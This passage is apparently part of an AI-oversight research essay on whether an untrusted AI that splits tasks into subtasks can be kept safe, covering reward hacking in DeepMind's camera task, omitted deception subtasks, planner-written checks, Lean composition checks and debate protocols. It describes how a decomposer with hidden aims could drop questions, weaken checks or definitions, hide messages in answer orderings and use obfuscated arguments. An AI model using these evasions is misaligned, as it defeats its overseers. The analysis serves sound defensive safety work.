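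The same applies to a decomposer that learns from rewards. If the town's council rewards it for subtasks that lead to a convincing final report, it learns to pick subtasks that make reports convincing. It is better for the council to have an engineer grade each subtask before anyone answers it, based on whether she can see how the answer would help choose a plant. The decomposer is then no longer rewarded for setting up an easy success later, but it is still rewarded for making a useless subtask look useful to her.

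*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives MONA some independent support. It reproduces another of DeepMind's tasks, in which a simulated agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. After ordinary training, the agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both boxes into the hole, whereas with MONA it pushes in one box as intended. The reproduction confirmed this difference. It also began to test approval from a learned model, since nobody has established how far the approval can depend on results before MONA stops working. DeepMind released the code for the grid task but could not share some details of how it trained the language models, so outsiders can check the grid result more easily than the test-writing result.

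### The question that never became a subtask

A decomposition can fail even if the AI isn't rewarded for making it fail. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, could answer questions better together than separately. In one of their methods, the model split a question into subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 0.8, and could comment on the other answers. The model then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it created 8.86 subtasks per question and passed 1.77 of them to people.

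GPT-5-mini was the decomposer, answered most of the subtasks and integrated the answers. The answers had no certificates, and the method relied instead on the model's confidence and some help from non-experts. The researchers tested the method on the questions the model had been least confident about. The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each approach got right, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

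| Source of questions | Questions | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (varied reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
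| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Subtasks helped most with questions that consist of separate steps. For example, a FACTS question might ask who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born, which someone can answer by looking up the year and then the election. The model passed almost half of the FACTS subtasks to people, who could search the web for each missing fact. On the long stories, the method beat unaided people but only matched the model alone. People can hardly have contributed to that result, since the model passed them just 0.5% of the subtasks.

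On GPQA, accuracy fell from 50% for unaided people to 8%, but there were only 12 questions, so the difference is five answers. The drop is 42 percentage points with majority voting and 19 if each person's answer counts separately. On some questions, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, passed none to people and still reached a wrong conclusion, and the step that combined the answers had no way to catch the mistake.

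The results on deception are harder to put down to chance. Each of these questions showed people or the model a record of an AI assistant at work and asked whether its behaviour was suspicious, yes or no. Someone who flipped a coin would get eight or nine of the 17 right. The subtask method got none. GPT-5-mini alone got 14, so it could usually judge these cases when it faced the question directly. (The paper's introduction describes the effect on deception as no gain, but its detailed results show this much larger loss.)

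Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found the reason by reading the subtasks. In these three cases, none of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. In a Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening and tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini made 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. In a Web of Lies case, it did check the false claim, but it asked people about sources and alternative motives.

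Certificates for the answers about weeds and cats would not have revealed the omission. Sending low-confidence subtasks to people did not reveal it either, because the model was confident about gardening. People could see the original question, but they were asked only to answer or comment on subtasks, so the one person who could have noticed the omission had no obvious place to report it.

The model also left out essential steps in some BIG-Bench logic puzzles. It translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence. Solving the puzzle meant finding which combination of statements could be true, but the model created no subtask for this and left it to the final step. A composition check would have caught the omission, because the translated statements alone do not imply a solution.

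These failures are probably plain errors, since GPT-5-mini had no incentive to turn questions about deception into questions about gardening. They also come from one model and one set of instructions for splitting questions. Without the 17 deception questions, the subtask method would have been slightly ahead, with 36 right answers out of 105 against 34 for people and 32 for the model. The researchers suggest identifying questions about deception beforehand and instructing the model to include subtasks that evaluate the assistant's behaviour. That might well work, but people would then be deciding in advance which question the subtasks must include. It would also do little against a decomposer that deliberately drops a question, whose list of harmless subtasks would look much the same as one produced by error.

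### A planner that writes its own checks

VeriMAP, a system from the company Megagon Labs and Purdue University, gives a model even more of the choices. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a strong model, the planner, splits a task into subtasks, specifies which results each one needs from the others, and writes checks for each result. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a model that judges the result. A cheaper model carries out each subtask without seeing the whole task. If a result still fails any of its checks after three attempts, the planner draws up a new plan, up to five times.

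The researchers compared VeriMAP with several simpler arrangements. In the table, the large model is GPT-4.1, which also plans, and the small model is GPT-4o-mini, which carries out the subtasks. "General checks" means a model judges each result against the subtask's instructions, without specific checks from the planner.

| Tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | Plan, no checks | Plan, general checks | VeriMAP |
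|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles (MultiHopRAG) | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics (Olympiads) | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

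Splitting a task can by itself lower accuracy. On school mathematics, the small model got 90% right when it worked on whole problems, but only 57% when GPT-4.1 planned the work and nobody checked the results. With the planner's checks and the chance to revise plans, accuracy rose to 94%. On hard tasks, much of the benefit comes from revising the plan. VeriMAP's score on the olympiad problems falls from 41% to 32% if the planner gets only one attempt.

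One olympiad problem shows how a planner can write a better check than a general reviewer. It asks whether some number *x* fails to solve the equation

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

for every value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction with the denominator *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4, which is zero when *x* is 2 or −2. Both numbers therefore look like answers. But at −2 the numerator is zero too, and the original equation holds for every *a*, so only 2 is correct. The small model gave both numbers. The general reviewer accepted this, while a Python check from VeriMAP's planner exposed the error, and the small model corrected it on the next attempt.

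Other results are less favourable. On the olympiad problems, VeriMAP beats the large model alone by only 0.4 percentage points. The 9.8-point gain that the paper highlights comes from using OpenAI's o3 as both the planner and the model working alone. With o3, VeriMAP scores 89% on HumanEval, against 95% for the single model. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scores 65% on the questions about news articles, against 84% for Claude alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a task, planning the task well may be harder than solving it.

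The planner's checks also accepted many wrong answers. The researchers report that with GPT-4.1 as the planner, 55.4% of the olympiad results were such false positives. This appears to be a share of all the problems. If so, the checks accepted more than nine in ten of VeriMAP's wrong answers, since it got 58.8% of the problems wrong. The checks did better on programming, where Python can test a result directly. On HumanEval, only 2.1% of results were false positives, though the checks rejected correct programs in 18.6% of cases.

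So a planner that is trying to help can write useful checks, at least for some kinds of work. The experiment cannot show what a planner with other aims would do, because VeriMAP's planner had no incentive to produce a wrong answer and nobody rewarded it for results that passed its checks. If someone trained it on such rewards, then like DeepMind's model, it could gain by writing easy checks. If it had a hidden aim, it could choose the subtasks and checks so that the result that served that aim passed and competing results failed. The cheaper models would be unlikely to detect this because they never see the whole task. A weak check also would not stand out as sabotage, given the high error rate on olympiad problems.

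### The experiment that is missing

Oversight researchers report weaker guarantees when the untrusted model does the decomposing. But none of these three studies tests the case that matters most here, in which a decomposer pursues an outcome of its own while every subtask answer carries a valid certificate. DeepMind's model comes closest, because its training rewarded something the researchers did not want, but it learned the trick during training and showed no sign of pursuing a separate plan. A decomposer that already had an aim might behave well under any reward scheme until misbehaving would advance that aim.

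The studies also used short tasks with known answers. DeepMind's model took two steps, and GPT-5-mini wrote its list of subtasks before anyone answered them. VeriMAP's planner could react to failures, but nobody studied whether it could use earlier results to steer a project towards a particular outcome. In each case the researchers had separate tests or an answer key that let them detect a bad decomposition, but the town has no answer key for its waterworks.

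A more direct test would give a model a secret preference for one of several plants and let it choose the subtasks, while a trusted program checked every answer. A second model without the preference would do the same job. Researchers could then compare how often each model got the council to build the preferred plant, and see whether the councillors could tell from the subtasks alone which model they had worked with.

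## When does checking the assembled whole make an untrusted decomposer safe?

If the council could check the finished project directly, it would not have to guess which model chose its subtasks. This is possible when people can state exactly what the whole must achieve, and the decomposer's aims then matter much less. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how an automatic proof checker lets mathematicians split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. With such a check on the whole, an untrusted AI system could plan a project that no person can follow, but it could not pass off a failure as a success.

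### The condition that the check must prove

Trusted people write a formal goal statement, *G*, before the work starts. The decomposer may then choose any subtasks it likes, as long as it states the result of each one formally. Call these statements *S*₁ to *S*ₙ. A trusted checker has to confirm that each of them has a valid proof, and that

(*S*₁ and *S*₂ and … and *S*ₙ) implies *G*.

The proof of this implication is the composition check. If it and all the subtask proofs are valid, *G* is true, no matter who chose the subtasks or why.

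The composition check and the proofs of the individual statements are both necessary. A decomposer could propose the statement 0 = 1, which would pass the composition check because it implies everything, but no solver could prove it. A decomposer could also collect a hundred proven statements about something irrelevant, which would fail the composition check.

A bad decomposer can still waste a lot of effort. It can propose a subtask that is harder than the whole project, one that only repeats *G*, or a false one that keeps the solver busy for months. People can run the composition check before anyone works on the subtasks, so a gap between the subtasks and the goal wastes little effort. Hard or false subtasks waste more because they look like any other subtask at first, but a time limit on each subtask caps the loss.

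Checking the assembled whole rules out a false claim that the project has met its goal, but the decomposer can still choose to fail. If one system works on many goals, it can reach the ones that suit it and fail at the rest. Every result would be true, but people would see a biased selection.

### A gap in a sorting program

The goal statement for a sorting program has two parts. For every input list, the output must be in ascending order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input, which means that every number occurs equally often in both. Suppose the decomposer proposes these subtasks:

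- *S*₁: show that the output is in ascending order.
- *S*₂: show that the output has the same length as the input.

The second rules out a program that returns an empty list, but a solver can still submit one that replaces every number with zero. That program turns [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. The zeros are in order and there are three of them, so both certificates are valid.

The composition check requires a proof that any output satisfying *S*₁ and *S*₂ is an ordered rearrangement of the input. No such proof exists, because [0, 0, 0] is a counterexample. The checker doesn't have to find the counterexample, because the project remains incomplete without a valid proof. A separate program can look for counterexamples to show people what is missing.

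The decomposer might add a third subtask requiring the same numbers to appear in the input and the output. This excludes the zeros, but a program could still turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3, 3]. That output is in order, has the right length and contains only 1 and 3, so the composition check fails again. The decomposer can fix this by replacing *S*₂ with the statement that every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. The two subtasks are then the two halves of *G*, and the proof is immediate.

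This repair is safe but hardly divides the work, since somebody still has to write the whole program. A more useful decomposition has one subtask for each part of the program:

- *S*₁: the function *insert* takes a number and an ordered list, and returns an ordered list that contains exactly the old numbers and the new one.
- *S*₂: the function *sort* starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers of the input one at a time.

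The empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps the list in order and adds one number from the input, so after the last insertion the list is an ordered rearrangement of the input. A proof assistant can check this argument, and the council doesn't have to understand it or know whether the earlier gaps were mistakes or attempts at sabotage.

### How provers invent their own lemmas

In mathematics, the subtasks are lemmas, smaller statements proved on the way to a theorem. Lean lets an author leave any proof blank by writing "sorry" in its place. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally, with a warning, and the author can use it in later steps. An AI prover can therefore state its lemmas without proofs and check whether they would imply the theorem before proving them.

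*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that proves properties of programs, checks that the lemmas imply the main theorem before it tries to prove them. Its instructions require the model to leave the proofs of the lemmas blank but to prove the main theorem from them with no blanks. They also suggest ways to split a theorem. For example, the model can split *A* = *D* into the lemmas *A* = *B*, *B* = *C* and *C* = *D* by finding a suitable *B* and *C*. Lean then checks that the three lemmas together prove *A* = *D*, and only afterward does the system work on proving each one.

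Provers that choose their own subgoals became prominent with *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). DeepSeek had its general model, DeepSeek-V3, split hard problems into subgoals. The company then combined the proofs of the solved subgoals with the general model's reasoning to make the initial training data for a prover. The trained prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems, but only 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which are from a harder undergraduate competition.

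Several systems from 2026 control more explicitly what the decomposer may change. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of AI agent. A planning agent may edit the proof plan, a second agent may edit the Lean code, and a third may only read and answer a true-or-false question. The plan stores the original theorem as an "anchor", and the planner revises the steps around it when a proof fails. The planner can invent, drop and reword lemmas any number of times while the theorem stays the same.

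Other systems rely partly on instructions to the model. *DreamProver* (2026) instructs a model to turn the blank steps of a proof into separate theorems without changing their conclusions. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids redundant lemmas and lemmas that only restate the assumptions. Such instructions may save effort, but an untrusted model can ignore them. The guarantee comes from the checker, which rejects the assembled proof if an altered lemma no longer fits.

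### Parts that verify alone but not together

*Insert* also shows how correct parts can fail to combine. Suppose its specification guarantees only that the returned list is in order, although the code also keeps all the numbers. *Insert* passes its own check. But when one method calls another, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses only the called method's specification and ignores its code. Dafny therefore can't prove that *sort* keeps all the numbers, even though the whole program works. Someone has to strengthen the specification of *insert* and prove that the code meets it.

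*Re:Form* (2025) describes DafnyComp, a benchmark that tests models on programs with several functions. Its specifications have to cover how the functions work together as well as what each one does. The researchers developed it after their model made large gains on DafnyBench, an older benchmark, and beat much larger commercial models. They suspected that the older test no longer measured real progress. *AxDafny* (2026) cites *Local success does not compose*, a benchmark paper on the same difficulty.

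Later results on DafnyBench are much better but not conclusive. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model now solves about 89% of the benchmark's tasks, up from about 68% in the original study. In these tasks, a model restores missing hints so that the verifier accepts an existing program. It doesn't have to repair a weak specification or build proofs across a whole codebase, where decomposition matters most.

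The company Axiom Math had AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebra and geometry of about 7,650 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company imposed only a partial hierarchy and the agents found tasks for themselves. The work contains thousands of theorems that build on one another, so a weak lemma in one chapter could have blocked many later results.

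Failures of this kind cause delay, but nobody receives a false certificate for *G*. Dafny rejects a working program when given the weak specification of *insert*, and the composition check rejects a faulty program in the example with *S*₁ and *S*₂.

### What people had to fix for the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a large real example. It is divided into 175,187 separate files, called modules (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody else had to judge this division, whether Alpöge or Claude chose it. One independent checker checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems of the exported proof in just over three minutes on a large computer.

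The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence: experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Because of these safeguards, people could ignore the decomposition.

The third reason is that the check guards against a substituted goal. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could define something weaker and call it the Riemann Hypothesis. The communities therefore wrote a separate file containing only the expert-checked statement from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement.

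Sutherland also checked which axioms the Riemann proof uses and found only Lean's three standard ones. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, so a decomposer could declare a convenient lemma as an axiom and everything after it would compile. The same check reveals blank proofs, because Lean treats them as an axiom.

The checker must also be sound. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious code and recommends the stricter comparison tool for them. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers for the Riemann proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found several in Lean's central checking program and in other checkers. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone told it to. His own checker comes with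 a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

Independent checking also takes suitable hardware. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This was reasonable between people who trust each other, but a checker who suspected the machine's owner would have to trust the machine in order to trust the result.

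### Definitions that nobody has read

A goal statement can be short and still depend on long definitions. Suppose someone in the sorting example defines "ordered" to mean that no number is smaller than the first one. The goal statement still reads "the output is an ordered rearrangement of the input", but [1, 3, 2] now meets it. The composition check will accept a program that produces this list, because the check uses the definition as written.

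Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural attempt to write this in Lean allows zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure may lead someone to notice it. A mistake that makes the goal too easy is worse, because the proof then succeeds.

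The table shows how many lines beyond Mathlib people must check to know what a theorem states. The number varies greatly. The figures come from Xena, the Lean and Mathlib communities, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

| Statement | Lines to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | None |
| A weaker result about the same function, from OpenAI | 9 |
| Classification of finite simple groups, from Axiom | About 5,600 |
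| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 |

The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom announced a formal proof of it, but Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against an accidental error, because if someone defined one of these groups wrongly, the correct group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence when an untrusted system writes both the definitions and the proof, because the system could widen a definition until the theorem became easy.

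Translating mathematics into Lean has become easy. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how Armstrong and collaborators translated several research results within two or three weeks. One was a 145-page paper of Armstrong's, which took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. Far more projects can now have formal goal statements, but people still have to read them. Two teams could write the same goal statement separately and have a trusted tool prove that the versions are equivalent. They could also test a definition by deriving known facts from it, for example that a group has the right number of elements. Both methods help most if the decomposer has no part in them.

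### Different answers that meet the same goal

Even a correct goal statement may allow many answers. Suppose the town sorts its unpaid bills by date and pays them from the top until the month's money runs out. Any order of bills with the same date satisfies *G*. A program could always put one supplier's bills ahead of others with the same date, so that this supplier is paid first, and the proof that the program sorts correctly would still be valid.

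The choice can also carry a message. Ten bills with the same date can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, enough to encode any four-letter word. The same danger led Christiano to discard a valid proof and keep one bit.

The town can remove this freedom by requiring bills with the same date to stay in the order in which they arrived. Each input then has only one acceptable output, but programs can still differ in speed. To sort a million numbers, a program that inserts them one at a time may need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. If *G* doesn't cover running time, a decomposer can choose the slow program and make the town's system too slow to use when there are many bills to pay.

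The composition check works best when only one answer satisfies *G*, as with the prime factors of RSA-260, or when people don't mind which of the valid answers they get. Otherwise, the decomposer still chooses among all the answers that satisfy *G*. Adding conditions to *G* narrows its choice, but someone has to think of them first.

### Who chose the problems in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. The release shows that even in mathematics, where formal goals are most common, checking the lemmas can leave much to other people's judgement.

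OpenAI's team built new collections of unsolved problems after earlier models had mastered easier ones, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 of these problems and published the results it considered significant. The 372 groups correspond to about 9% of the problems. OpenAI says that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, the model mostly planned its own proofs, while OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

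| Choice | Who made it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems to pose | OpenAI | Nothing formal |
| Which lemmas to use | Mostly the model | Lean, where a complete formal proof exists |
| Whether the formal statement matches the problem | OpenAI, presumably with its model | People who compare the two |
| Which results to publish | OpenAI | Nothing formal |

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in the release come with a complete formal proof. Xena counts 290 theorems with some Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper alongside a valid Lean file could easily assume that it does.

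The formal proofs seem to have been useful. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of these had been formalised, as Xena notes. OpenAI revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Three withdrawals are too few to compare the error rates of formalised and unformalised papers.

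A smaller release, of ten earlier results, had better coverage. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model formalised every argument. Checking ten statements by hand is also far less work than checking hundreds. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the larger release matched the original problems.

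OpenAI reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and only special cases of another 27%. A special case can be valuable, but it is not what OpenAI had asked for. If the solver may replace the goal with a weaker statement and prove that instead, it is choosing *G*. People can prevent this by fixing the formal statement before the solver starts and comparing it with the final theorem, as the communities did for the Riemann Hypothesis. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for the October release. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs, while International Business Times reports that OpenAI published none.

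OpenAI made the selection and had ordinary reasons to show its best results. None of this suggests that the model steered the company. But a model with its own aims could use the same openings if people let it choose the problems, word the theorems and decide which results to report.

The goal statements also omit why mathematicians wanted the answers. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics. A proof can meet *G* without teaching anyone anything. ČT24 reports that an independent advisory group had also objected to testing closed models on hard mathematical problems. A formal proof can't settle that objection, which is about whether companies should set these problems at all.

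### Projects without a formal goal

Most projects have no formal goal statement. A composition check would have stopped GPT-5-mini from replacing a question about deception with ten questions about gardening, but nobody can yet define "the assistant is deceiving the user" precisely enough for a program to prove it from the answers.

The town could write a formal goal by simplifying what it wants. Among the plants on the public register with a capacity of at least 70, it might ask for the one that costs least over thirty years. If the register contains only the three plants, the answer is plant C, because A is too small and B costs more. A composition check would confirm this whatever order the AI system compared the plants in. But if the minimum capacity were 80, only B would qualify. So the choice between 70 and 80 decides which plant the town builds, and that choice depends on a forecast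 of the town's growth that no one can prove.

Plant C is also the one whose acidic water would dissolve lead from the old pipes. Since the goal statement doesn't mention the pipes, the check certifies C as the right choice. A decomposer could get C chosen without cheating, by helping the town write a clear, reasonable goal statement about cost and capacity and then proving that C meets it.

The town can still formalise the requirements it is sure about, such as a maximum cost, a minimum capacity and, once an engineer has thought of it, a limit on acidity. A program can then reject any plan that breaks one of them, provided the town has reliable measurements to give it. The decomposer can still influence which of the remaining plans is chosen, and the harm it can do depends on how much those plans differ in ways the town cares about.

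## Can a second AI system keep the decomposer honest?

The composition check passed plant C because the town's goal statement doesn't mention the pipes. A second AI system might have mentioned them if the council had rewarded it for finding faults in the first system's work. Researchers have studied this kind of arrangement mainly as debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The parts of their arguments usually aren't certified, so a debater can lie about a part as well as about the whole.

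### Following one branch of an argument

In recursive debate, the first system splits its claim into subclaims that together support it. An opponent picks one subclaim to contest, and the first system splits that one in turn. This repeats until a person can settle the disputed subclaim directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large software change, and its opponent claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent contests a step that uses a library of ready-made code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can now check the version and name a winner without reading the rest of the code.

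The method is attractive because the judge sees only one branch of a very large argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras doesn't use recursion, but its debaters have to write out the whole argument.

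Recursion works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false. Otherwise the opponent may follow a true branch to the end and lose, even though the top-level claim was false.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can exploit this by making arguments that are too long to search and contain only a few false steps, when neither debater knows where those steps are. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

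For example, a fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, which a computer can calculate with about a dozen squarings, so 8,051 is not prime. This remainder doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable test of this kind, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

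A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The debater divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true. The opponent has run the fast primality test and knows that one is false, but can't tell which without in effect factoring the number. The opponent picks an interval at random, and the dishonest debater divides it into ten more. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, and the chance that the opponent has picked the right interval every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The judge divides the 600-digit number by the one they have reached, finds that it isn't a factor, and the honest side loses.

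Barnes and Christiano also show how to hide a flaw in an ordinary logical argument. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Splitting each of them in a similar way gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds, there is one false claim among 1,024.

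The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. An honest debater might prove that the fast test is reliable, and the dishonest one could reply that the proof has an error without being able to say where. Both debaters are then making the same claim about each other's arguments. Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would cause real trouble, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore means little. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. For every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that nobody could easily tell from an honest one.

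### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover splits the claim into subclaims and must also find the mistake. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability *p* that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns *p* into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small opening reward if this matches its own answer.
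2. The prover says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A second random draw picks one combination. A fixed combining rule turns it into a verdict *m* on the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. This becomes the new claim, the estimator's probability for it becomes the new *p*, and the debate returns to step 2.
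6. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces *m*. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the prover can't adapt it to the way the debate has gone.

After the opening reward, the prover's reward in each round is

*rᵏ* × *a* × (*m* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The number *r* is below 1, and *k* counts down to zero, so later rounds count for more and the human verdict counts for most.

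To see how an honest prover wins, suppose the claim is that the river can supply plant B in a dry August. The prover offers three lines of evidence: flow records, satellite images and the experience of a town downstream. The rule accepts the claim if at least two hold up, and all three do. The estimator gives the claim only 40%, which the prover says is too low. If the estimator then treats the lines of evidence as independent and gives each 90%, the claim is 97% likely under the rule, and the prover earns 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57 on average, before the weighting by *rᵏ*. To avoid this loss, the estimator must keep the claim at 40%, which requires giving at least one line of evidence 60% or less. The prover picks that one, the judge confirms it, and the prover earns at least 0.4 in the last round.

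A dishonest prover with ten intervals does worse. The estimator has run the fast test, so it assigns "this number is prime" a probability of zero. It treats exactly one interval as containing the factor and gives each an equal chance, so every subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If the prover answers "too low" for an interval, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. "Too high" also averages zero, so the prover can gain on average only if it can identify where the factor is.

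### What the theorem promises

Let *V* be the prover's total reward, *d* the depth of the debate, and ρ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors (*r* = 1/ρ). The theorem has two parts.

Completeness says that honesty pays. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument isn't too sensitive, then it has a strategy that earns on average

E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

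against any estimator, however powerful. The two conditions may fail on a small share of questions.

Soundness says that lying doesn't pay. Whatever the prover does, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can hold it to

E[*V*] ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a prover that always answers correctly can earn at least 1/256. One that is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus the margin. Training that rewards the prover for winning should therefore push it towards correct answers.

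The estimator's cost grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. The exponential factor arises because *q* subclaims can be true or false in 2^*q* combinations, and the estimator needs a probability for each. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims. For nine, about as many subtasks as GPT-5-mini made per question in the experiment with the gardening conversation, it is 134 million. The prover can use fewer subclaims and more rounds, but its reward for honesty shrinks with every round, so the estimator needs a smaller margin. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might manage with much less.

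The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator, because it constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training would have to find it.

### Arguments that survive small errors

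Suppose someone's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable, where ρ is the sensitivity, if the resulting probability for the whole claim is off by at most ρ × ε, no matter how the subclaim errors are related.

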